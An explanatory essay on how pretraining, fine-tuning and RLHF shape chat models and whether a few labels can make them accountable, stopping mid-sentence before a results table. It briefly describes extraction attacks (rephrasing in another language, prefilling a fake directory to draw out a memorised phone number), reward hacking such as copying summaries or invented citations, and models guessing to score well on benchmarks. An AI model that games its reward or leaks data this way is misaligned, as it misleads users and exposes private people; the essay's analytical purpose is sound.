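# Whether RLHF and fine-tuning on a few thousand labels make a self-supervised language model reliably accountable

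## How a chat model is trained, and what accountability would require

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that companies have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Nearly all of their training text has no human labels. Engineers gather it mostly from the internet, and the right answer at each step is simply the next piece of the text, which is why this is called self-supervised learning. People supply a much smaller amount of material by writing sample answers or picking the best of several. The best-known way to train a model on those picks is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

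Developers use that smaller part to turn a text predictor into an assistant, and also to keep the assistant from stating falsehoods, repeating private details from its training text or reproducing copyrighted books. Whether it can do this reliably enough for someone to answer for the results depends a good deal on how the procedures work.

### Pretraining

Text enters a model as tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a whole word or a part of one such as "-ing". Llama 3, a model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and went through more than 15 trillion tokens of text, according to a tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. At each position the model gives a probability for the next token, and an optimiser then adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. The quantity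 it minimises is the negative log probability of each next token, summed over the document and averaged over all documents:

loss = −Σⱼ log p(xⱼ | x₁ … xⱼ₋₁)

If a web page contains the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.05 after the first five words, the loss at that position is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. If training raises the probability to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.22. If another page mistakenly has "Lyon" in that place, training on it raises the probability of "Lyon" in the same way. The loss formula doesn't account for whether the text is true, or whether the next token belongs to somebody's phone number or a copyrighted novel. Zeng and colleagues remark that people commonly understand this task as encouraging the model to memorise everything in the training set. That overstates what ends up in the weights, but it describes fairly well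 where the minimum of the loss lies.

The product of this stage is a base model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how one continued the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base gave George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law and some facts about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model built on Llama 3.1, produced two sentences with Bush's name and his dates in office. The base model already supplied the name, and further training changed where the text stopped and what it looked like. This is one easy example, but it is the sort of change people have in mind when they call post-training (all the training after pretraining that shapes a model for use) a matter of style.

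### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, continues the training on pairs of prompts and desired answers. The loss stays the same, as Lambert points out. Engineers merely mask the prompt, so that the sum runs over the tokens of the answer y and treats the prompt x as given:

loss = −Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | x, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

SFT also adjusts the model in smaller steps than pretraining does. OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had a peak learning rate (the setting that scales each adjustment) of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT. So SFT is a short stretch of further next-token prediction on carefully chosen text. It raises the probability of the answers shown, including any mistakes in them, and has no examples of bad answers to make less likely.

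### Comparisons, the reward model and reinforcement learning

RLHF adds bad answers to the training data, ranked against better ones. The historical example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its base model GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, began with SFT on human-written answers, and then had the contractors rank between four and nine model answers to the same prompt from best to worst. A ranking of K answers gives K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four answers give six pairs and nine give 36.

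From these pairs they trained a reward model, a language model whose last layer gives a single number, r, for a prompt and an answer. The link between scores and human choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that the labeler prefers A. If A leads by one point, the chance is 73%, and if it leads by two, 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The formula predates language models by decades. Zeng and colleagues trace this family of models to studies of how people tell stimuli apart and choose between means of urban transport. The formula can be derived by assuming that a person picks the option with the higher value of r plus random noise, and that the noise follows a Gumbel distribution.

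The predicted probability that a labeler prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding ten to every score changes no probability, so Ouyang and colleagues had to set a zero point themselves, by shifting the scores until the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero. This is a problem for controlling factual error, because a comparison sets no minimum standard. If both answers are invented, training still raises the score of the one the labeler prefers.

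In the last step InstructGPT receives a prompt and generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifts the weights towards higher-scoring answers. Left alone, this process tends to find answers that the reward model overrates. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

r(x, y) − β log [ p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ]

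Here p₀ is the model after SFT, p is the model in training, and β, which they set to 0.02, fixes the strength of the penalty. If training could maximise the average of this quantity exactly, the result would be

p(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

which Zeng and colleagues give as the general solution for this type of penalty. Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its score. An answer with no probability at the start gets none at the end, and an answer with some never drops quite to zero while its score is finite. The second half of that sentence can mislead, though. At β = 0.02 a gap of a single point multiplies the odds by e⁵⁰, about 5 × 10²¹, and "not quite zero" would then be zero for any practical purpose. The actual run covered 256,000 answers and presumably stopped far short of that optimum.

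Reinforcement learning, the stage meant to correct the effects of pretraining, lowered InstructGPT's results on several public benchmarks. The team therefore mixed the original next-token objective back into this stage, with eight pretraining examples for every answer that the reward model scored.

### How small the small part is

| Stage | Material | Size of training set |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (GPT-3) | Unlabelled text | 300 billion tokens |
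| SFT | Prompts with written answers | 12,725 prompts: 11,295 from labelers, 1,430 from customers |
| Reward model | Prompts with 4 to 9 ranked answers | 33,207 prompts: 6,623 from labelers, 26,584 from customers |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts only, no human labels | 31,144 prompts, all from customers |

The figure for pretraining comes from Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, and the others from Ouyang and colleagues. Prompt counts can be converted into tokens using the answer lengths in the InstructGPT paper. The written answers averaged 38 tokens for prompts supplied by contractors and 88 for those from customers, which makes roughly 555,000 tokens of demonstrated answers, or one for every 540,000 tokens of pretraining. Even the 12,725 figure overstates the number of distinct examples, because the team made some by taking one instruction and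 varying the sample questions attached to it. The rankings yield between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, depending on how many answers each labeler saw. But pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass when the team treated them as separate data. The SFT and reinforcement learning runs for the largest model together took under 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

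The labels' share of the training tokens is a poor guide to how much they changed the model's behaviour. Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. More important for factual error, Ouyang and colleagues told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling training data, and reversed that order only for the final evaluation. The comparisons used to train the reward model were therefore mainly judgements of helpfulness.

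Training recipes have grown since. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the Allen Institute's later open model, describes three stages: SFT, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs without a separate reward model, then reinforcement learning in which an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct, replaces the human judge. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) lists the sizes of two public datasets from that project, one with 2,152,112 SFT examples and the other with 259,922 preference pairs. "A few thousand labels" fits the lightest recipes, but it is well short of InstructGPT's roughly 46,000 labelled prompts and tiny compared with a current dataset. Larger datasets do not necessarily contain more human judgement, though. Lambert writes that the million or so SFT examples for Tülu 3 are mostly synthetic text from other models, and such text is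 not a label in the sense of a signal from a person.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, a paper about a chat model trained on 1,000 examples, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model picks up nearly all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment then teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to answer people in. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis and inferred that a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a base model.

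If post-training only selects among formats that the base model can already produce, a developer who wants cautious answers with sources would need only enough examples to pick out that manner of writing. This would make the model easier to control. But post-training would not remove the false associations, phone numbers and passages from novels that the model learned during pretraining, and a prompt that selects another format might bring them back out.

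If the superficial alignment hypothesis is wrong, and post-training substantially changes a model's knowledge and capabilities, then labels might correct a false belief or erase one the model does not express. They might also introduce new errors, and a thousand examples would no longer seem enough. Whether the hypothesis is true or false, it partly supports and partly undermines both the view that control is easy and the view that it is hopeless, so neither view follows directly from the claim that alignment is superficial.

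Lambert grants that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially, but he thinks the hypothesis is wrong in the big picture. Such changes often fail to carry over to harder skills, he argues, and reinforcement learning on mathematics problems raises base models' scores across a range of reasoning tests, which is hard to call a change of format. The reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, took only about 5% as many processor hours as the pretraining of its base model, and he expects post-training's share to keep growing. He concludes that light post-training recipes are probably the only ones that merely draw out what a model learned in pretraining.

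Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that nobody has precisely defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "subdistribution of formats", so supporters cite small datasets or small changes to the weights, while critics test whether performance levels off quickly. For factual error, the vagueness matters most in deciding whether "I don't know" is a format. The sentence itself surely is, and a handful of examples could teach it. But using it on the right questions requires some internal signal of which answers are unreliable. The hypothesis does not settle whether that signal exists or whether a few labels can connect it to the sentence.

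### Three conditions

"Accountable" has several meanings in law and engineering. As a working definition, a model is accountable when it meets a stated standard at a known rate, that rate holds as conditions change, and a failure can be traced to a cause that someone can correct. This is narrower than legal liability and separate from it, so whether a model meets these conditions does not settle whether anyone is liable for the harm it causes.

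*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) reports that ChatGPT 3.5 falsely described Lemley, a Stanford law professor, as liable for misappropriating trade secrets. Version 4.0 did not make the claim, but two outputs are too few to show whether that was progress or luck. A standard here would be something like "no false accusations against named people", and finding the error rate would take a fixed list of names, a fixed set of questions and a count of the false accusations. The rate has to be measured because, according to the paper, models of this kind rarely come with any theoretical guarantee that their outputs will be safe.

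For leakage, the hard part is making the measured rate hold across different ways of asking. Suppose the pretraining text contained a private person's phone number, and a chat model refuses all of a thousand plain requests for it. If the model then reveals the number when someone asks in another language, or types the first lines of a made-up directory for it to continue, the thousand refusals measured only one way of asking. OpenAI filtered personal details out of the prompts in InstructGPT's training set, but such a filter cannot remove what the base model has already learned from its pretraining text.

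When a model reproduces two pages of a novel, the cause is easy to identify, since copies of the novel were in the pretraining text, but the right correction is less clear. More labels could make the model more likely to refuse, and an output filter, a program outside the model, could block the passage before the user sees it. Both leave the text in the weights. If the standard covers only what users see, a good filter may satisfy it, but then it is the whole product, including the filter, that should be called accountable. Removing the cause requires changing the weights that store the passage or training again without the book.

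Lemley's case is worse in this respect. A false sentence like that need not have appeared anywhere in the training data, so there may be no page to delete. The only explanation Henderson and colleagues can suggest is that his articles on trade secrets put his name near the topic.

The small labelled set has the advantage that people can read it to look for the causes of a model's faults, whereas nobody can read through the 300 billion tokens used in pretraining. InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length over simple questions, such as what happens to a pumpkin hit by a cannonball. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was because they had told labelers to reward epistemic humility. They also noticed that the model tended to go along with false premises, and thought this was because the training set had too few prompts containing them. The paper does not test either explanation, but each suggests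 a cause that a named team could correct within weeks.

### Who answers for the output

Strictly speaking, people are accountable for what a model produces, not the model itself, and several groups of people help shape any one answer. *Focusing on Fine-Tuning* (Ohm, 2024) identifies four points at which someone can shape a model's output. Pretraining costs tens of millions of dollars or more, which limits it to the richest companies and countries. Anyone with a base model, some data and the know-how can fine-tune, at a cost of a few dollars to millions. Any user can write a prompt, and deployers, the firms that put a model into a product, control the filters.

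Ohm argues that law and policy should concentrate on fine-tuning because it offers the best balance of power, precision and disruption for many problems, though not all. This is about the strongest general case for post-training. But if, as he says, anyone with a copy of the weights can fine-tune, then someone else can fine-tune the model again after a careful developer has finished, and a rate measured before that is weak evidence about the model afterwards.

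Training a model to follow instructions gives some control over its output to whoever gives the instructions. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced less toxic text than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the two models were about equally toxic, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

Ouyang and colleagues list several groups who shaped their labels: the contractors who ranked the answers, the researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions, and the customers whose prompts determined which subjects came up. If a reward model favours a confident falsehood, any of these groups may be at fault. A usable claim of accountability therefore has to name both the responsible party and the behaviour. For example, a company might answer for a stated error rate in one product, with specified filters switched on and a specified range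 of prompts.

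## What theory says a small training signal can guarantee

A company that promises a stated error rate would like to know, before testing, how low training can push that rate. For RLHF, theory can answer part of this exactly, because there is an explicit formula for the solution to the objective with its penalty.

### The ideal result of RLHF

Averaged over a model's answers to one prompt, InstructGPT's penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of p from the starting model p₀, written KL(p ‖ p₀). A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. With its constant written out, the ideal result already given is

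p*(y) = p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all answers and makes the new probabilities add up to one. Solving this for r and putting the result into the objective gives

average r − β KL(p ‖ p₀) = β log Z − β KL(p ‖ p*)

Z does not depend on p, so the right-hand side is highest when its last term is zero, which happens only when p equals p*. This proof appears in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026), but the result is much older. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to work on control theory from the 2000s. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats it as Bayes' rule, with the old probability as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. On that reading, the labels update the probabilities the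 model learned in pretraining.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The starting model gives the unwanted answer a probability of 0.2, and that answer's reward is 4β lower than the other's. Its odds start at 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Training multiplies them by e⁻⁴, about 0.018, which leaves odds of 0.0046 and a probability of about 0.46%. The answer is now more than forty times rarer, but the chance of getting it at least once in 1,000 independent samples is still 1 − (1 − 0.0046)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%.

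If training reached the optimum and the scores were right, a mild preference against an answer would be enough to make it very rare. Each further tenfold reduction in its rate takes only another 2.3β of reward, so a rate of one in a million needs a gap of about 12.4β. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, that gap is a quarter of a point, which on the Bradley-Terry formula corresponds to labelers choosing the better answer 56% of the time.

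The same arithmetic applies to mistakes. At that β, the gap of 4β in the example is 0.08 of a point, equivalent to a 52% preference. If the gap has the wrong sign, the probability of the unwanted answer rises from 20% to 93%.

### Where real training departs from the ideal

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) analyze this problem in general by comparing a model trained on a perfect reward with one trained on a learned approximation. The loss from using the approximation depends on exp(error/β), where the error is the difference between the two rewards for a given answer and β is the strength of the penalty. The same error therefore does more damage when the penalty is weaker. The researchers also argue that Bradley-Terry training doesn't keep this error small, because it captures which answer people prefer but not by how much.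 Averaging the scores of n reward models reduces the damage at a rate of 1/√n if their errors cancel out on average, but errors from a preference for confident answers that every labeler shares would not cancel.

The optimiser adds its own errors. As *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out, PPO and related algorithms optimise substitute objectives that only approximate the one solved above. Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured the shortfall for a 1-billion-weight model trained to summarise Reddit posts and a 7-billion-weight model trained to give safe answers. For each amount of drift from the starting model, they estimated the highest average reward any method could reach and compared it with the results of real training runs. PPO and a related algorithm, GRPO, stayed well below this limit at every amount of drift they tested, even after an extensive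 search for good settings.

A run below that limit has drifted further than it needed to for the reward it gained. It must have changed some probabilities more than the formula prescribes and others less, and a plot of averages does not show which happened to any particular unwanted answer. Real training can therefore leave either more or less of a behaviour than the ideal would.

Best-of-N, which came close to the limit in the same tests, requires no further training of the model. It draws N answers, scores them all and outputs the one with the highest score. In the two-answer example with N = 4, the user sees the unwanted answer only if all four draws produce it, which has a probability of 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. This takes four times as much computation per reply, and it depends just as heavily on the scores. If the reward model ranks the two answers the wrong way round, the user gets the unwanted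 one 59% of the time.

PPO learns only from answers the model generates during training. InstructGPT's training run generated 256,000 answers to about 31,000 prompts, or roughly eight per prompt. Once an answer's probability on a given prompt has fallen to 0.46%, eight more samples would include it only about 4% of the time, and the reward model can't penalize an answer that isn't sampled. However, if a product always outputs the most probable answer instead of sampling at random, a user who types that prompt will never see the 0.46% answer.

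The optimum is also defined separately for each prompt, and the objective averages only over prompts in the training set, so the formula gives no target for any other prompt. On those prompts, the model's behavior depends on how changes to its shared weights generalize. The result may be better than expected, if a refusal learned in English holds in Portuguese, or worse, if a habit of helpfulness extends to requests the labelers never saw.

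Someone may also search for the bad prompts deliberately. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) proves, within its theoretical framework, that if a model has a nonzero probability of showing a behaviour, some prompts can trigger it, with a probability that increases with prompt length. The ideal RLHF model meets this condition for every answer the starting model could give, as long as the answer's score is finite.

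### Why base models state falsehoods

How much the labels have to correct depends on the errors that remain after pretraining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derived a lower bound on a base model's errors that holds even if its training text contains none. Three of the paper's four authors listed OpenAI as their affiliation. *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in 2026.

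Their method is to show that generating true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Next they imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can sit this test. It counts a text as valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The result is

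model's error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures miscalibration, the difference between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the threshold and the total that the training distribution gives them.

The proof treats the two sides of the threshold separately. A false text above it has a weight of 1/(2|E|) in the test, but the model generates it with a probability greater than 1/|E|, so the generation error there is at least twice the classification error. Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are valid texts that it rejected. A calibrated model gives all texts below the threshold about the same total probability as the training distribution gives those rejected texts. Valid texts can account for very little of the model's total, because there are at most |V| of them, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be on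 false texts.

Suppose a person's birthday is missing from the training text, and a model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, 364 of which are errors. Each date gets a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as an error. It is therefore wrong on every valid item, which is half the test. The bound is then 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's real error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%, so the bound is nearly exact in this case.

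For facts like these, with no pattern to learn, the paper connects the error rate to how often facts appear in training. Suppose there are N training examples, a share s of them are facts that appear exactly once, and every question has at least m possible wrong answers. Then, with 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. That minimum is approximate. For a perfectly calibrated model, the full formula puts it at about 19% with a billion examples and under 8% with a million.

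The theorem uses the facts seen only once to estimate the probability of facts never seen. It does not claim that models forget what they have seen only once. In a large sample, the share of items that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Capitals of countries occur many times, so for them s is zero and the bound does not imply any errors, which fits the observation that models seldom get them wrong.

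No number of ordinary labels can close this gap, because one person's birthday carries no information about another's. Labels can teach a model to say "I don't know", however, and the theory allows for this. A model that abstains where its training text would have given an answer no longer matches the distribution of that text, so δ grows and the bound, which includes the term −δ, weakens.

Kalai and colleagues write that "hallucinations are inevitable only for base models". Their example of a system that never hallucinates combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. They also reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the pretrained model was well calibrated and became less so after reinforcement learning. On their theory, a model has to lose some calibration to make fewer errors, but a loss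 of calibration doesn't prove that errors have fallen, since a model can also become miscalibrated by becoming overconfident.

### Grading and the value of "I don't know"

If models can abstain, something else must explain why confident errors persist after post-training. Kalai and colleagues look for the explanation in the benchmarks that developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, grades on a ten-point scale, and under its instructions an admission of ignorance could score 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors could score 5 or 6.

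On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, since it declined to answer most of the rest. Ranking the two by accuracy alone puts o4-mini first, even though it made nearly four times as many errors.

The remedy they propose is a penalty, stated in the question itself. Choose a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). For a model whose answer has a probability c of being right, the expected score from answering is

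c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3. (The preprint misprints it as 2.) A model that is 60% sure would then expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 from answering, against 0 from abstaining. At 90% it would expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 and should answer. Plain right-or-wrong grading is the special case t = 0.

For the *Nature* version, the team tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all released in the second half of 2025. They compared each model's ordinary answers with a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The safeguard lowered all four models' plain accuracy; Gemini's fell from 0.71 to 0.61. When a wrong answer lost one point, the safeguard raised Gemini's score from 0.43 to 0.52. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard helped every model at every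 penalty, although at zero penalty the model used it to pick the better of two answers instead of abstaining.

The same experiment also had a less encouraging result. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero, although the questions stated the penalty. They would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions. The preprint cites earlier evidence that a model's internal activations carry information about whether its answers are correct, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the preprint, says that knowing one's limits takes much less computation than being accurate. That may be so, but this information was evidently not well connected to the decision to answer, even in models with far more post-training than a few thousand labels.

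It isn't obvious that RLHF comparisons could make that connection. A labeler who knows that an answer is false can mark "I don't know" as better. The Bradley-Terry score then reflects how consistently people made that choice. Nothing in the procedure sets the penalty for an error at three times the value of a correct answer, or at nine times for a question about drug doses. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the complaint about benchmarks to reward models, which it says can instead penalise abstention and favour confident answers regardless of correctness.

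*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) questions how much the theory explains, though it presents itself as a complement to the theory and not a correction. It notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but do not separate the two empirically. The difference matters to developers because a better scoring rule could remove much of the problem with little effort if incentives are the main cause. If the model mostly lacks knowledge, the same rule would leave it honest but often declining to answer.

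Invented references are an awkward case, as the paper itself acknowledges. Books and articles are usually mentioned many times, on personal pages and in other people's bibliographies, so few of them should be facts seen only once, yet models have been notorious for making them up. The paper suggests that a neural network may be a poor way to store a catalogue. It also concedes that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, and that sorting replies into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" ignores hedged answers and the difference between a small error and a dangerous one.

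The claim that benchmarks keep models guessing is also less certain than the proof that guessing earns more points. It depends on what developers select for, and OpenAI acknowledges in its post that evaluations do not directly cause the errors.

### Imitation and reward

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, made a related argument about the labels themselves, and credited its core to a talk by John Schulman of OpenAI. It concerns questions that a model must answer from what it learned in pretraining. If the model already learned the fact, supervised fine-tuning on a correct answer reinforces the desired habit of drawing on stored knowledge. If it didn't, the model may simply memorise the new question and answer, which is harmless but not very useful. Or it may generalise, and learn to give specific answers that it has no knowledge to support. The person writing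 the answers cannot tell which facts the model has learned, so even a dataset of entirely true answers can teach the model to make things up.

Reinforcement learning scores the model's own attempts. Invented answers are mostly wrong and lose points over time, so the model can learn to answer from stored knowledge or abstain. Goldberg suggested a high reward for a correct answer, a medium-low one for abstaining and a strong negative one for an error. He added that this is "not easy to get right", partly because the model may learn to abstain too often. Kalai and colleagues later gave a formula for essentially the same scoring rule.

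Another difficulty he noted follows from the formula for the ideal result. If a model never says "I don't know", the reward can't reinforce that answer. If the starting probability of abstaining is one in a million, a lead of 4β raises it only to about 0.005%. If a short round of supervised examples has first raised it to 5%, the same lead raises it to 74%. Goldberg proposed training on supervised examples first and with the reward afterwards. A small number of labels could plausibly be enough for the supervised step, but the second step needs a reward that depends on whether the model's answer to each question was right.

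The argument also applies to training on another model's output, which makes up most of some current SFT datasets. The two models will have learned different facts, so a student that copies a stronger teacher learns to give confident answers it has no basis for, and may also learn to abstain on questions it could have answered.

Goldberg wrote that this argument "provably holds", which is too strong because its key step is a guess about how models generalise. In the comments below the essay, one reader objected that in the InstructGPT paper's own results, the model with only supervised fine-tuning invented facts less often than the models after RLHF, the opposite of what one would expect from the argument. Another replied that this held only for the largest model size and by a small margin. Others doubted the premise, because if fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, an unfamiliar answer might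 just become a newly learned fact, as it would in pretraining. Experiments that fine-tune models on unfamiliar facts can test this step directly.

A developer can also get round this argument while keeping supervised training, by asking the base model each question several times and writing "I don't know" as the label for the ones it gets wrong. These labels are specific to one model, so they would have to be made again for the next.

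### What a held-out test can certify

None of these results lets a developer calculate a failure rate from the number of training labels. With labels kept out of training, the developer can use ordinary statistics to estimate an upper limit on that rate. Suppose a team draws 3,000 prompts independently from the kind of traffic a product will receive, and people check every answer and find no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.1%. The team can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%.

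| Independent tests without a failure | Upper limit on failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures per billion answers, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | about 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 1 million |
| 33,207 (as many prompts as InstructGPT's reward model had) | 0.009% | about 90,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | about 1,000 |

Three thousand checked answers are thus a good way to detect common failures. Such a test would miss the unwanted answer in the earlier example, at 0.46%, about once in a million tries. It would miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers 74% of the time, and that failure would happen 100,000 times in a billion answers. Whether that is tolerable depends on how serious the failure is, which the table doesn't take into account. It counts a wrong date for a battle the same as a false criminal accusation.

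The limit applies only to prompts like those in the test, taken as a whole, and it can be much higher for one kind of prompt. If 1% of the traffic is questions about private individuals, a random sample of 3,000 contains about 30 of them. If the model fails on none of those 30, the upper limit for that group is still 9.5%. The limit does not apply to people who try to extract phone numbers or pages of a novel, because they choose their prompts for that purpose and keep trying until one works. The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they catch half, the limit doubles to 0.2%.

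The same label can't both train a model and independently test how it handles new prompts. After training on a prompt and its correct answer, the model may do well on that prompt only because it has learned that item. Holding the label out keeps the test independent, but then the label doesn't improve the model.

Reusing a test set also makes it unreliable, and this is harder to notice than training on it. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model on the same 3,000 prompts, and each version has a true failure rate of 0.1%. Each has a 5% chance of finishing without a failure, and if those chances are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one does. Reporting that version's clean record as a 95% guarantee would be wrong, even though no version was trained on the test prompts. The developer would need a fresh set of prompts for the chosen version, and another after any later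 fine-tuning.

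## Experiments that build an assistant from few labels, or none

In 2019, three years before InstructGPT, OpenAI tried RLHF on GPT-2, a base model with 774 million weights. It first tried to change the tone of a story, a modest aim for which a small number of labels was enough.

### Tone and summaries

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had GPT-2 continue short book excerpts for about a sentence. Contractors picked the happiest of four continuations or, in a separate task, the most vividly descriptive. Labelers preferred the models trained on 5,000 of these choices to the original 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 choices made no visible difference, as labelers preferred the resulting models to the 5,000-choice models only 52% and 53% of the time.

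Summarization was harder. The team collected up to 60,000 labels each for summaries of news articles and Reddit posts, and kept collecting during training so that the labelers saw the model's latest attempts. The resulting model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, which made up 98% of its news summaries and 71% of its Reddit summaries.

Copying did make the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind against the source text:

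| Model | Accurate news summaries | Accurate Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without further training | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised training on human-written summaries | 19 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| RLHF with 60,000 labels | 29 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Supervised training, then RLHF | 20 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

Training on human preferences greatly reduced false statements, but the model achieved this by copying, which works only when the prompt contains a true text. Someone who asks a chat model whether a named professor has ever lost a lawsuit gives it nothing to copy. The last row is also discouraging, because the model that started from human-written summaries paraphrased more and got facts wrong much more often, even after the same preference training.

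OpenAI had told the labelers to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying. OpenAI's post about the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), explains that labelers want to work fast and can do so by choosing summaries that copy the source. The labelers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit. The researchers disagreed, finding the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. Labelers even preferred a copy of the source's first three sentences to the trained model's summaries.

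More labels of the same kind would not have fixed this, because the reward model had learned what the labelers actually rewarded. Better instructions might have helped, but only up to a point, because even the researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time when picking the best of four Reddit summaries or story continuations. Random guessing would give 25%. The researchers agreed with the contractors 46% of the time on the summaries.

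One accident from this project bears on whether people can trace a failure to its cause. A bug in a code change flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty that kept the model close to ordinary language. Training therefore pushed the model toward the lowest possible score while its text stayed fluent. Labelers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The failure was easy to trace to this one bug, but the team was asleep during the run and couldn't stop it, because they found out only when it had finished.

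### Eighty answers written to a policy

Two years later OpenAI tried supervised fine-tuning with far fewer examples. Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, chose eight sensitive subjects and wrote down a position on each. On health, for instance, the model should not diagnose conditions or prescribe treatment. They then prepared 80 questions and had a professional writer answer them in 40 to 340 words each. Seventy questions covered broad subjects such as history and science, and ten went at categories where the model had done badly. The whole set takes up about 120 kilobytes, against 570 gigabytes for GPT-3's training text, or roughly one part in 4.75 million. (OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021), the accompanying post, gives a percentage that is a hundred times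 too small.)

The test had five new questions per subject. Each model answered every question three times, and three people who did not know which model had written an answer rated it from 1 to 5 for agreement with the stated position. For the largest GPT-3 the average ratings were:

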